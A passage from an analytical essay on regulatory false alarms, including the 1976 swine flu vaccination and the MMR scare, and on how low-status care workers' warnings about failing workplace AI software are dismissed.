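The other three false positives were American decisions to restrict food irradiation, to plant extra corn against a blight that did less damage than expected, and to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu in 1976. The flu decision followed an outbreak at an army base in which one soldier died. The experts who met President Ford voted unanimously for mass vaccination. One member of an earlier advisory committee had suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee barely discussed the idea. About 40 million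 people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because the vaccine appeared linked to a rare neurological disease. The epidemic never came, which suggests that experts who agree can persuade a government even when they are wrong.

Cox (2007) argued in *Regulatory False Positives* that the journal review on which the chapter was based had labelled highly uncertain risks "real", for example because nobody knew of a safe level of exposure, or because regulators had assumed that children would swallow contaminated soil. If he is right, some of the 28 "real risks" could be false alarms too. The Scientific Alliance, in an opinion piece published by Cambridge Network, called the 2013 report "highly political" and the confidence threshold subjective. It also wrongly said that the review treated the danger of the MMR vaccine as unsettled, when the review described large studies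 that found no link with autism. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are rare.

Their figures don't establish how rare false positives are, because uncertain cases could never count as false. They classed 32 cases as either a real risk or a false positive, and four of them (one in eight) were false. That share isn't a general error rate, because most of the 88 cases came from a few works by critics of regulation.

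The MMR case shows that a mistaken warning can do harm even when it produces no regulation, and so falls outside the review. A 1998 medical study of 12 children suggested that the vaccine might be connected with autism. Later research found no connection, and ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for its findings, but by then vaccination rates in Britain had fallen. Mistaken warnings from pilots or nurses could do harm in the same way, for instance by persuading colleagues to switch off an alarm that works.

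### Whose warnings count

People in low-status jobs may find it harder to get their warnings heard. In *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work*, Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on AI in American social work, home care and schools, and drew on more than ten years of their own fieldwork. Women make up about 85% of home care workers and social workers and 77% of schoolteachers. Occupations with more women tend to have lower pay and status, even after researchers account for education.

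Kawakami and colleagues describe a loop that starts when developers misunderstand what workers do. The developers therefore leave workers out of the design and test the software in ways that favour it. Managers then require workers to use the software and blame them when it fails. Because the workers appear to have failed, their next complaint is easier to dismiss. In social work, for example, agencies used software to screen reports of child maltreatment and judged it by measures that did not match the decisions social workers were trying to make. When classroom software disappointed, developers and school districts often blamed teachers' incompetence.

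The loop is plausible, but the review was not systematic and covered only undervalued occupations, so it can't show how much worse those workers are treated than surgeons or pilots. High status doesn't guarantee being listened to. AECL dismissed the concerns of two hospital physicists, and John Hawley's 1992 warning about Patriot went unheeded.

Comparing doctors and nurses in California doesn't settle the question either. Doctors won their law on insurance refusals, while nurses lost their bill on overriding software. But the doctors' law restrained insurers, whereas the nurses' bill would have limited their own employers' authority. The nurses also won another bill, and they have large unions, which can make up for some of what they lack in status.

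Home health aides have much less support. Kawakami and colleagues report that most lack benefits such as paid time off, and that others often don't regard them as part of the healthcare team. Researchers and companies that designed technology for home care tended to put the needs of institutions and higher-status professionals first. An aide who notices that a scheduling program leaves a frail client alone too long may have nobody to tell except the manager who bought the program.

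Some social service agencies withdrew AI tools after a backlash from frontline staff, though an agency that withdraws a tool voluntarily can bring it back. None of the fourteen warnings in the comparison came from a care worker, but care workers may have given warnings that left little record because a manager dismissed them in conversation.
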